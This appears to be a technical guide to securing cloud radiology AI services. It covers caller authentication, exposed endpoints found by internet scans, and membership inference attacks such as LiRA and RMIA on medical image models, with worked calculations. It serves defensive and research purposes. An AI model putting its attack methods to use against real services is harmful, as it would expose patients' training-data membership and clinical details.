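# Securing Cloud-Hosted Radiology AI Against Model Inversion and Adversarial Queries

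## How a cloud radiology model is queried and what its answers can give away

Radiology AI is software that reads medical images or helps a radiologist read them. Depending on the product, it names findings, marks where they are, outlines organs or drafts the report. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 692 AI algorithms for clinical use by December 2023, 531 of them for radiology.

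A hospital can install a radiology model on its own hardware or pay for it as a cloud service, as five radiology societies explain in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, favour local installation because it keeps scans behind the institution's firewall, and they note that many applications run on a workstation with a single graphics card. A cloud service removes the need for even that hardware, but it puts the model behind an inference endpoint, a network address that accepts an input, runs the model on it and returns the output. A query is one request and its answer, and the caller is the person or program that sends the request, with or without permission.

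Callers can learn more from the model's answers than the vendor intends. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) warns that an untrusted user who sees only a medical model's predictions may be able to copy the model or extract details about the patients in its training data.

The running example is an invented service whose model returns a probability for each of 14 chest findings. The vendor trained the model on 100,000 images from 30,000 patients and sells it to 40 client hospitals. Each hospital sends up to 300 studies a day, so the service receives at most 12,000 queries a day. Someone who gained access to one hospital's account could send 9,000 queries in 30 days without exceeding that hospital's normal daily peak.

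### The path of one chest X-ray

The X-ray machine sends its image to the hospital's PACS, the system that stores medical images. It sends the image using DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical imaging, which stores the patient's details in a header alongside the pixels.

The study goes from the PACS to a gateway, a small server inside the hospital that prepares it to be sent out. *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow* (Villringer, Sokiranski and colleagues, 2024) describes three German hospitals where the gateway removed identifying details, encrypted the images and sent them through a virtual private network to the vendor's data centre in Hamburg. Microsoft's *Accelerator Gateway* encrypts and compresses studies, and it only opens outbound connections, so the hospital's firewall doesn't have to accept any connections from the internet.

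At the far end, a server receives the study and an orchestrator (the program that decides which images go to which model) inspects it. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the orchestrator at the University of Pennsylvania rejected 1,706 of the 2,697 CT studies that reached it in 60 days because they failed technical criteria such as slice thickness. The model runs only after this inspection. In the German hospitals, it ran for a median of 18 seconds, while the round trip took roughly nine to twelve minutes.

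The answer then returns to the PACS. The Pennsylvania server sent back coloured overlays for the radiologist to check and sent the measurements separately to the reporting software as a DICOM structured report, a machine-readable form with a field for each value. The German service embedded a PDF in a DICOM object. Both groups worked with CT, but a chest X-ray would pass through the same components.

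The service should check the caller's identity where the request enters the cloud, before the orchestrator or the model processes the study. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do, such as which model it may query and how often. A private tunnel shows which hospital's network the traffic came from, but not which machine sent it, so an infected workstation that can reach the gateway may look just like the PACS. The gateway therefore needs its own list of systems it accepts studies from, and the endpoint needs to check every query, even if the gateway has already checked it. Microsoft describes the encryption and the outbound-only link but not how the cloud side recognises a caller. An outbound-only link protects the hospital from the internet, but it does not protect the model from somebody inside a hospital.

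### What the answer contains

For the same chest X-ray, an endpoint could return anything from a row of yes-or-no findings to a page of text. The sizes below are calculated for typical formats, before compression.

| Form of answer | What the caller receives | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Yes or no for each of 14 findings | 14 bits |
| Graded label | High, medium or low for each finding | 22 bits |
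| Probabilities | 14 numbers to four decimal places | 186 bits |
| Embedding | 768 numbers that summarise the image inside the model | 25,000 bits |
| Segmentation mask | Yes or no for each pixel of a 512 × 512 image | 262,000 bits |
| Heat map | The weight of each pixel in the prediction, on a 224 × 224 grid | 401,000 bits |
| Written report | Free text | Varies |

(Strictly, a hard label names only the top class. A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so here it means one yes or no per finding.)

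The size of an answer limits how much it can reveal about the training data, but the real amount may be far lower. A lung mask is large, but most of it follows from the anatomy in the scan that the caller supplied. Returning probabilities instead of labels adds few bits but matters a great deal, because attacks on training data exploit small differences in confidence. Rounding or truncating the scores removes some of that fine-grained signal, according to *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*. Returning only hard labels reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, because some membership attacks listed by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), work from predicted labels alone.

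Heat maps can leak information about a model's training data, a risk that gets too little attention. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of explaining a prediction, including heat maps, on models that classify small photographs and traffic signs. Its attack identified training images from the explanation alone, without the label or probability. The figures should not be applied to radiology, but the mechanism does not depend on what the images show. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features of the input, also strengthen hard-label attacks. A vendor that reduces its output to hard labels but keeps the heat map may therefore gain little protection.

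With written reports, the worry is that the model repeats its training text. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) note that medical language models can memorise and reproduce protected health information. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* adds that rare and unique passages are the most exposed, which in a radiology archive would include unusual diagnoses.

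An embedding can also reveal whose scan it came from. Bajar (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, took embeddings from five public encoders (models that turn an image into an embedding) and tried to match them to other scans of the same people. The best match was the right patient up to 99% of the time on one dataset and more than 90% on another. The attacker needed the public encoder and other MRI scans to compare. The risk is to anyone whose embedding a service returns, stores or shares, rather than to the patients whose scans trained the model, so embeddings do not count as anonymous data.

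Real products mix these forms. The German service graded each haemorrhage as probable, very probable or almost certain. The network behind these grades computes a number between 0 and 1 for each type of haemorrhage. A commercial chest X-ray tool in *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* gives a rating of high, medium or low, plus the side and the lung field. A viewer can hide a value that any other caller would receive, so anyone who judges a service should inspect each field of the message that the endpoint sends rather than rely on the radiologist's screen.

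### Why training leaves a trace

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a penalty for wrong answers on the training records. For a model that reports several findings, the usual penalty is binary cross-entropy. If the label records pneumonia and the model gives pneumonia the probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*; if the label records none, it is −ln(1 − *p*). Moving *p* from 0.90 to 0.98 on a training image with pneumonia cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.020, so training can keep lowering the loss long after the answer is right. The loss doesn't include X-rays outside the training set, so the model improves on those only as far as they resemble the training images.

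"More confident" here means closer to the recorded label. For a patient with healthy lungs, an unusually low probability of pneumonia is therefore a sign that the patient was in the training data.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by training 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. For every patient, 100 models had learned from that patient's earlier records and 100 had not. The two groups gave significantly different predictions for many records, in chest X-rays as well as electrocardiograms and emergency-department data. When the researchers divided the models at random instead, no record showed a significant difference. The effect was strongest on the training records but carried over to later records of the same patient. Most of the shifts in predictions for later records were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage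 points. An attacker might therefore be able to use a newer X-ray of the person instead of the exact image that the vendor used.

Overfitting makes this leakage worse, but preventing overfitting does not always remove it. In their audit of privacy risks, Knolle and colleagues took deliberate steps against overfitting and still found patients whom an attacker could pick out almost perfectly. Theoretical work also suggests that where many cases are rare, a model may have to memorise some of them to reach its best accuracy.

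Accuracy on new patients does not reveal the problem either. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) attached two different final stages to the same chest X-ray encoder, and both diagnosed about equally well. The attack's AUC (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation) was 0.694 against the simple stage and 0.907 against the larger one.

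A probability of 0.98 does not by itself show that a record was in the training data, because some pneumonias are obvious and any competent model would give them a high probability. The attacker has to know what the model would have output without that record in its training data. To estimate this, the attacker trains or obtains a reference model that was not trained on the record.

### Access to the model, and four attacks

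What an attacker can do depends on how much of the model they can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its parameters, the numbers set during training. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use the same interface as ordinary users, and it treats white-box analysis mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. It also recognises a range of grey-box attacks between the two. If the vendor of the example service had built its model on a public encoder, a caller who guessed which one would already know most of the parameters.

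The 40 hospitals have black-box access. The vendor's engineers have white-box access, as would a thief who took the model file. Installing the model locally keeps the scans at the hospital but puts the model's parameters on the hospital's machine.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker, who already has the record, submits it to the model and judges whether the answer is more likely to have come from a model trained on that record than from one that wasn't.

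Model inversion uses a model's outputs or parameters to reconstruct features or images from its training data. NIST notes that the classic version produces images that resemble a class in the training set but cannot directly recover the training images.

In model extraction, an attacker sends the model chosen queries and trains a copy on its answers. The copy's parameters don't have to match the original's, because a copy that performs about as well is still valuable to the attacker.

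An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. An attacker with black-box access can search for one by submitting altered versions of a scan and watching how the model's answer changes.

These attacks differ greatly in how many queries they need. Knolle and colleagues needed only one query to the target model (the deployed model under attack) for each record whose membership they tested, and that query need not look odd. Extraction and black-box searches for adversarial examples depend on many answers, so a limit on queries can hinder them.

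### Stolen scans and inferred patients

People often run together two quite different harms under the heading of a "leak" from medical AI.

One is plain theft, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. If a server that stores scans lets anybody connect, an intruder can download the images and whatever their headers contain. The amount an intruder can take depends on how long the service keeps its copies. The Pennsylvania server deleted images a week after processing. On the same schedule, the example service could hold 84,000 studies at its peak, all from people the 40 hospitals had examined in the past few days. Removing names does not fully protect patients, because the anatomy itself can identify them. *LAPIS* (2026), a paper on anonymising chest X-rays, cites networks that recognise patients in a large public collection with an AUC close to 0.99.

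The other harm is to the 30,000 training patients, whose scans may never have been on that server. The attacker receives only the model's answers. Ruth Ntumba, who reported on the privacy audit for Imperial College London, notes that "attack" here does not mean hacking. The attacker must also know something about the person beforehand, which for an image model usually means having one of their scans. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) uses this condition to distinguish membership inference from direct exposure of data.

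The attacker then learns one fact, and how sensitive it is depends on who the training patients were. In the example service, membership shows only that a person once had a chest X-ray at a hospital that supplied the data, which is not very sensitive. If the vendor had trained the model only on patients of a tuberculosis clinic, membership would amount to a diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues give the published example of a model that predicts from blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against cancer, and whose training data includes only people with cancer.

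The remedies also differ. Closing the open server and deleting old studies deals with the theft, but neither step changes what the model learned, and a hospital with a valid account still receives its answers. TUM (2026), the Munich university behind the audit, lists strict access control among the countermeasures. Such control reduces the number of people who can try an attack, but an attacker can pose as an ordinary user. Knolle and colleagues point out that even federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their scans, offers no protection here because the attack works on the finished model.

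## Finding open endpoints and controlling who may call them

Access control protects only the endpoints it is applied to, so the first step is to make an inventory of them. An inference endpoint is part of an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists poor inventory management among the ten main risks in its *API Security Top 10* (2023). NIST's 2025 guidelines on protecting APIs in cloud systems also list an API missing from the owner's records as a risk.

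### What belongs in the inventory

A vendor that sells only one product may run its model in several places. In the table, "API gateway" means the cloud component that checks callers, not the gateway inside each hospital.

| What to list | Why people overlook it | What an outsider gains if it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Production endpoint | An older version stays up after an upgrade | The answers that hospitals pay for |
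| Test copy | Engineers start it for a week and leave it running | The same answers, often without limits or logs |
| Research demonstration | A university partner runs it on its own account | Often raw probabilities and heat maps |
| Model server behind the API gateway | Staff assume that only the API gateway can reach it | Answers without any check on the caller |
| Image server beside the model | The hospital's PACS team runs it, not the AI team | Patients' scans and the details in their headers |

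A test copy needs the same protection as the production endpoint. It usually loads the same model file, so its answers can reveal the same information about patients in the training data, even if engineers send it only synthetic scans.

No single record lists every endpoint. The cloud bill shows the machines the vendor is paying for but not the ones a research partner runs. Domain and certificate records show the names staff have given to servers, and storage logs show who has copied the model file. Once the vendor has compiled a list, it can send each address a request without a credential, first from outside its own network and then from inside a client hospital's network, and note which ones respond. Each entry should also list an owner, the model version, the fields the endpoint returns, the permitted callers and a removal date. The date matters most for test copies and demonstrations,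 because they rarely have anyone assigned to switch them off.

### How endpoints come to be open

Some software doesn't require a password by default. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a Trend Micro study, give the example of Orthanc, an image server that before version 1.5.8 left authentication off by default even when an administrator enabled remote access. This does little harm on a developer's laptop, but on a cloud machine it lets in anyone who finds the address. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found a similar problem in AI projects whose setup examples contained ready-made credentials. Anyone who follows such an example without changing the credentials has a password that is already public. Both problems have been known in radiology for years. The American Hospital Association (2020) passed on a US government alert about default passwords,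 hardcoded credentials and missing authentication in PACS software, which affected at least 23 systems and products.

A vendor can also accidentally give away its API key by building it into a desktop viewer or web page, because everyone with a copy of that program then has the key. Scrambling the key only delays its discovery, since the program has to unscramble it before use. Health Canada's *Centricity™ PACS Workstation* notice describes a related weakness in a GE HealthCare product, where someone could identify the service login credentials. The recall began in June 2025 and covered all lots. It is safer to keep the service's key on a server and have each user of the viewer log in personally.

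If a hospital uses the same key for its gateway, a research group's script and a trial of a new viewer, all three look like one caller to the vendor. If a researcher then posts the script online with the key inside, the vendor can't block the key without also stopping the clinical service, and it may hesitate for hours while the hospital arranges a replacement. Giving each machine its own key would let the vendor block only the script.

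The last route bypasses the API gateway. Model servers often have no login of their own because their designers expected them to sit behind another component. If a firewall rule lets the whole internet connect to the model server, a caller can avoid the gateway's authentication, limits and logs. Huq and Alves warn that one misconfigured security group, the cloud equivalent of a set of firewall rules, is enough to expose an image server this way. The model server should have no public address and should accept requests only from the orchestrator, which needs its own credential.

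### What internet scans have counted

Three security companies have published relevant scans. All three sell products for finding or protecting exposed systems, so their methods deserve as much attention as their totals.

Huq and Alves collected their data in November and December 2025 from Shodan, a search engine that indexes devices connected to the internet. They kept only servers that gave a valid reply to a DICOM connection request, and they tried to remove honeypots, the decoys that researchers set up to attract intruders. That left 3,627 servers in more than 100 countries. They cite an earlier Aplite study that found over 3,800 in 2023, so the problem persists.

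Only five of the 3,627 servers used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM, though others may encrypt their traffic on a different port. Almost all of them (99.56%) accepted a connection addressed to a default AE title, the name by which a DICOM system identifies itself. A well-configured server accepts connections only from approved names. But these names are not secret, and any caller can use the CT scanner's name, so this check is better at stopping stray connections than at stopping a determined intruder. An accepted connection also does not prove that the server would have handed over images, since Huq and Alves relied on Shodan's records and did not examine the servers.

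About 31% of the servers (1,119) ran on cloud platforms. Of those, 462 were in a single Microsoft Azure region, so a few large deployments may account for much of the cloud total. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which sells cloud-based reporting software, says in *Mitigating Cyber Risk* (Hardner, 2026) that recent radiology breaches have tended to involve on-premises systems and older technology. In the scan, 69% of the open servers were on-premises, but this share can't confirm or refute his claim without a figure for how many cloud and on-premises servers exist in total.

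Modat's *Exposed to the Bare Bone* (2025) reports a far larger figure of more than 1.2 million healthcare devices and systems reachable from the internet in August 2025. Modat searched its own scan data for everything tagged as healthcare, and it acknowledges that the results may include honeypots. According to Imaging Technology News' *European Cybersecurity Firm Finds 1+ Million Healthcare Devices, Systems Exposed Online* (2025), the count covers more than 70 types of system, from MRI scanners to hospital management software. It includes about as many systems in Ireland as in Germany, which suggests that the locations partly reflect where companies rent servers. The total is a poor guide to how many patients are at risk. Modat's individual finds are better evidence of that risk, because its researchers opened some systems and saw brain scans with patients' names and scan dates.

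The third scan covered AI software. Marr's team at the security company Intruder searched public certificate logs, which record the names of websites and servers, for names that suggested AI. They found about two million hosts, including more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models. The team sent "Hello" to those that listed a model. In Intruder's account, carried by The Hacker News (2026) in May, Marr reports that 1,652 servers, or 31% of those running Ollama, answered without requiring a credential. Some of the models appeared to be for processing sensitive medical data.

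Marr says the problem is growing, because Cisco found 18% of such servers open in September 2025. The two teams may have sampled different servers, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend. The differences between products within Marr's own scan are more informative. Only 24 of more than 12,000 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, lacked authentication (about 0.2%). Such a wide gap probably has more to do with each product's default settings than with how careful its users are. A vendor choosing software to serve its radiology model should therefore check whether a fresh installation accepts requests without authentication.

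These scans count image servers, a broad mix of healthcare systems, and language-model servers. None gives a separate figure for radiology inference endpoints, and it would be a mistake to apply the 31% to them. A commercial radiology service with paying hospitals has a stronger reason to identify its callers than someone trying out a chatbot, but its forgotten test copies may be no better protected than that chatbot.

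### Recalls, break-ins and the radiology guidelines

Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), says in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that there are no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. Chen also says such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to check without the data. Individual cases are known, including an intrusion into a radiology PACS, mentioned by Huq and Alves, that exposed nearly 300,000 patient records and led to US federal enforcement in April 2025. The intruders stole stored records and did not need to query a model.

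Several recent recalls concern the systems that feed such a model. In *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, Yesil (2026) reported in November that a flaw in Intelerad's IntelePACS lets attackers hijack administrators' sessions, then change or delete studies and lock out legitimate users. The FDA classified the recall as Class 2, the middle of its three levels, and Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it worked on a patch. Attackers take over the session after the real administrator has logged in, so a strong password does not prevent the attack.

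The flaw matters to an AI vendor because the PACS is a trusted source of queries. An intruder who controls it may be able to send studies through the hospital's gateway and read the answers. Those queries would reach the cloud with the right credential and from the right network.

Two GE HealthCare recalls show that the login can be a weak point. *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) traces one recall to authentication on a server that works with the CT scanners. Radiology Business' *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers* covers the other, in which user credentials might be visible on the local workstation. Someone who reads a password off a hospital computer can send queries to a vendor's cloud even if the vendor has secured the cloud itself.

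AI is also shortening the time that a weakness stays hidden. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon had found a flaw exposing sensitive data in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google did not name the vendor. Attackers can use AI to search for flaws too, and some gaps between discovery and repair are already very short. Marr's team sampled installations of one AI tool and found serious known vulnerabilities in over 90% of them. When the team checked again a week later, a new flaw that let attackers run their own code had come out overnight, and none of the installations had the fix. Under these conditions, an obscure address is poor protection and a yearly inventory is too slow.

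SIIM and the American College of Radiology (ACR) endorsed a white paper on imaging security in August 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it notes that on-site and cloud systems, including AI, "can boost efficiency but also create weak points", and recommends that imaging departments control access, secure devices and prepare for breaches. An outside cloud or AI supplier may also become a single point of failure if nobody actively manages it, according to Hardner's account of the white paper. In the example service, a stolen administrator account at the vendor could affect all 40 hospitals at once. In 2026 the ACR approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which it describes as the first of its kind. The white paper is more useful than the practice parameter for deciding who may reach a system,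 but a vendor still has to choose the mechanism for controlling access.

### Four ways to recognise a caller

An API key is the simplest way to control who may call an endpoint. The vendor generates a long random string, gives it to the hospital and keeps only a hash, a scrambled form that cannot easily be turned back into the key. The hospital's gateway attaches the key to each query, and the endpoint hashes it and looks up the account with the matching hash. This stops anonymous callers if the connection is encrypted. However, keys tend to end up in scripts, log files and old backups, and anyone who copies one can use it from anywhere.

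OAuth 2.0 client credentials reduce how often the gateway has to send its long-lived secret. The gateway sends its identifier and secret to an authorization server and requests permission to use a model, such as the one for chest X-rays. The server checks them and returns a signed access token that might last an hour. The gateway attaches the token to its queries, and the endpoint checks the token's signature, expiry time, intended service and permission. When the token expires, the gateway requests another.

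In the example service, someone who steals an API key and uses it unnoticed for 30 days can send 9,000 queries at one hospital's normal peak rate. At the same average pace, a stolen one-hour token allows about 12. But a thief who takes the client secret can keep requesting new tokens, so the secret needs as much protection as an API key would. The gateway can avoid sending a secret by signing its token requests with a private key, so that the authorization server holds only the matching public key.

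Mutual TLS verifies the identity of both ends of a connection, whereas ordinary TLS, the encryption that websites use, normally verifies only the server. The endpoint requests a certificate from the hospital's gateway, which is a signed statement that ties a name to a public key. The gateway sends the certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The endpoint then checks that signature, confirms that the certificate has not expired and that a trusted authority issued it, and looks up which hospital the name belongs to.

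With mutual TLS, the private key never crosses the network, so it can't leak through eavesdropping or request logs. Storing the key in hardware that blocks export makes it harder to copy. Mutual TLS mostly fails because of setup mistakes. Often the API gateway checks the certificate, then passes the hospital's name to the model server in an ordinary text field. A caller who reaches the model server directly can then enter any hospital's name. Certificates also expire, and if nobody renews one in time, the hospital stops receiving AI results.

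A private network link restricts access at the network level. The hospital and the vendor set up an encrypted tunnel, or a cloud provider gives the service an address that exists only inside the hospital's network. The vendor then removes the public address, so internet scans no longer find the endpoint, and a stolen API key is useless to anyone who cannot get onto the link. But the link does not identify which machine sent a query, and NIST's 2020 guidance on zero-trust architecture rejects network location alone as a reason to trust a caller.

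The methods also differ in how easily the vendor can replace a credential or cut one off.

| Method | What a thief needs | Routine replacement | Emergency cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The key | Issue a second key, move the machine over, delete the first | Delete the key, and clear any stored copy of the earlier check |
| OAuth client credentials | The client secret, or a token that is still valid | Add a second secret, switch, delete the first | Disable the client; existing tokens may work until they expire |
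| Mutual TLS | The private key, or control of the machine | Install a new certificate before the old one expires | Stop accepting the certificate, and close connections already open |
| Private link | Control of a machine that can reach the link | Change the tunnel's keys at both ends | Close the link, which cuts off the whole hospital |

Staff should practise the last column before they need it. In particular, they should time how long a blocked credential goes on working.

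API keys suit a service with thousands of small customers whom the vendor never meets. A radiology vendor with 40 hospitals already installs a gateway at each one, so it can install a certificate at the same time. It makes sense to combine a private link to keep outsiders from reaching the service, mutual TLS to identify the gateway, and short-lived tokens to carry its permissions. OAuth allows the authorization server to tie a token to the gateway's certificate, so that a copied token fails on any other machine. Inside the hospital, the gateway should require certificates from the PACS and scanners that support encrypted DICOM, and accept connections from the rest only if both the network address and the AE title are known.

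### What each client organisation may do

A service can authenticate every caller and still give one hospital another's results. For example, a hospital might request the result for study 5001, then change the number to 5002 and receive a report on another hospital's patient. OWASP calls this broken object level authorization and puts it first in its 2023 list of API security risks. An endpoint prevents it by taking the hospital's identity from the credential, never from a field the caller fills in, and checking on every request that the hospital owns the study. Long random study numbers are harder to guess, but they don't replace this check.

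Each user or system should also have only the permissions its job requires. A hospital's gateway needs to submit studies to the models the hospital has bought and collect its own results, but it does not need to create accounts. The hospital's administrator needs to replace keys and see usage figures but has no reason to query the model. A vendor engineer may need error rates without seeing any patient's result. The system should reject any request that the vendor has not expressly allowed.

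The same applies to each part of the answer. If radiologists see only "high", "medium" or "low", the gateway's permission should cover that rating but not the probabilities, heat map or embedding. OWASP's list of risks also includes returning fields the caller should not see. A research partner who needs probabilities can have a separate account with its own permission and expiry date.

Each machine in a hospital should have its own credential, but the quota should apply to the whole hospital so that it can't raise its limit by registering more machines. The vendor also needs a routine for disabling credentials on the day a contract or research project ends. Health-privacy law may require this kind of access control anyway.

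### Attackers with valid accounts

Authentication identifies the account that sent a query, but not the reason for the query. A competitor could buy a subscription, perhaps through another company, and use it to copy the model. Vendors can make this harder by checking who customers are before opening their accounts, and by giving trial users only hard labels on a limited set of scans. Neither measure helps against a dishonest employee at a genuine hospital.

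Stolen accounts are probably the more common worry. Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist at the US hospital group AdventHealth, told Healthcare in Europe that hospitals overlook credentials stolen off site, which attackers can use to get in through clever phishing. A second login factor helps protect the service's administrators, but it does little for the gateway, which has to send studies even when nobody is there to approve them. Someone who takes over the gateway can use its certificate without copying the private key.

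Login checks will not catch a membership test that takes one ordinary-looking query from a valid account. Quotas can slow attacks that need thousands of queries, unless the attacker splits them among accounts at several hospitals.

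## Working out whether a patient's scan was in the training data

Membership inference starts with a record the attacker already has, such as a known person's chest X-ray. High confidence alone doesn't prove that the model was trained on that X-ray, so the attacker has to estimate what the service would have answered if the vendor had trained the model without it.

### Comparing two explanations

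Whether or not the training data included the X-ray, the model's confidence could fall anywhere within a range, because it also depends on the other patients in the training data and on chance during training. To find the range for each case, the attacker can train many reference models, half with the X-ray and half without, and run the X-ray through all of them.

Raw probabilities bunch near 0 and 1, so the attacker converts each probability *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.73 becomes about 1.0 and 0.88 becomes about 2.0. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed that these logits roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean and a standard deviation are enough to describe each range.

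Suppose the models trained with the X-ray have a mean score of 2.0 and those trained without it have a mean of 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The service returns a probability of 0.924, which converts to a score of 2.5. That is one standard deviation above the mean for models trained with the X-ray and three above the mean for the others. The first curve is about 55 times as high as the second at 2.5, so this answer is about 55 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data. A score of 1.5 would be equally likely either way. The attacker picks a threshold for this ratio. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more training records.

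The AUC for a single record measures how well the two ranges separate:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models trained with the record, and μ_out and σ_out are those from models trained without it. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. In the example, the means differ by 1.0 and the square root of 0.25 + 0.25 is 0.707, so the AUC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. If someone picked one model of each kind at random, the one trained on the X-ray would give the higher score about 92% of the time.

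A real attacker has only one deployed model and no such pair to compare. If this attacker accepts a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the test will detect the X-ray in only about 14% of the models trained on it.

To know which probability to look at, the attacker also needs the record's label, which is the set of findings listed for it in the training data. A scan can have several of the 14 possible findings at once, so Knolle and colleagues rescaled the model's outputs to sum to one, then added up the rescaled values for the findings recorded as present. A caller who receives ordinary probabilities can do the same calculation.

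### LiRA and RMIA

The method described above is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini's team published in 2021. Many earlier attacks classified a record as training data if the model's loss on it was below a threshold, and used the same threshold for every record. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, such an attack was right 60% of the time when half the images were training images. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, because easy images can have low loss even if the model wasn't trained on them.

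LiRA sets a separate threshold for each record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% (the share of images outside the training data that an attack wrongly flags), it found 8.4% of the training images, while the attack that used a single threshold for all records found none. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) agree in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that adjusting the threshold to each record greatly improves the attack.

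The drawback is that the attack needs many reference models. Carlini's team used 256 for most experiments, although the benefit levelled off after about 64. Half of them must include the target record, so an attacker who becomes interested in a new person has to train more. An offline version avoids this by using only models trained without the record, which the attacker can prepare in advance. The attacker then checks whether the service's score is implausibly high for a non-member. This version found at most 20% fewer members than the full one. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact design of the target model. In one test, using the wrong network design cut the detection rate only from 5% to 4%.

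Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the requirement to one or two reference models. Their method, RMIA, makes up for the missing models with comparison images:

1. The attacker divides the service's confidence on the target record by the reference model's confidence on it. If these are 0.92 and 0.80, the ratio is 1.15.
2. The attacker does the same for a set of comparison images. One might get 0.70 from the service and 0.68 from the reference model, a ratio of 1.03.
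3. The RMIA score is the share of comparison images whose ratio the target record beats, if necessary by a chosen margin.

The comparison images show how much the two models' confidence normally differs, so the attacker can see whether the gap on the target record is unusual. If the attacker sets no extra margin and flags only records that score higher than 99% of the comparison images, the expected false-positive rate is about 1%. With one or two reference models, RMIA found two to four times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Researchers disagree about whether RMIA or LiRA is stronger when the attacker uses many more reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA always performs better, while *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites later comparisons that favour LiRA above 128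 reference models.

### An audit of seven medical datasets

Researchers first tried both attacks mainly on everyday photographs. Knolle and colleagues applied them to medical models, using seven datasets, in an audit that *Nature* published in June 2026.

| Dataset | Records used | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 |
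| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown |
| FairVision | 28,542 images of the back of the eye | 28,542 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency-department records | 201,213 |

Knolle's team trained 200 target models on each dataset, each on a random half of the patients, as in their memorisation study. This let them calculate an AUC for each record with the formula above, whereas researchers usually train one target model, attack every record and report one average. Many patients had several scans, and an attacker who recognises one of them has identified the patient, so the team gave each patient the highest score among their records.

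In every dataset, a small group of patients had scores close to 1.0, but they were too few to raise the average across all records much above guessing. Carlini's team described two imaginary attacks with this problem in mind. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first is a real threat to anyone. Individual risk can be just as far from the average in practice. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a record from Aerni's team that an attack detected 99.9% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, when the average detection rate was 4%.

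Larger models left more patients vulnerable. On the skin images, the share of patients who reached an AUC of 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model in the scaling experiment to about one in ten with the largest. CheXpert showed a similar rise from a lower level. Most of the audit used small networks and shrank images to 64 × 64 pixels, so its main results may understate the risk from a larger commercial model.

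The most vulnerable records also came disproportionately from groups that were rare in the training data. Knolle's team compared the most vulnerable 1% of records in each dataset with the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared in that 1% almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the team had trained these models only to predict breast density and had given them no tumour labels. Mammograms showing extremely dense breasts appeared more than eight times as often as expected. In the emergency-department data, patients with Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) appeared more than twice as often as expected, Black patients 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often.

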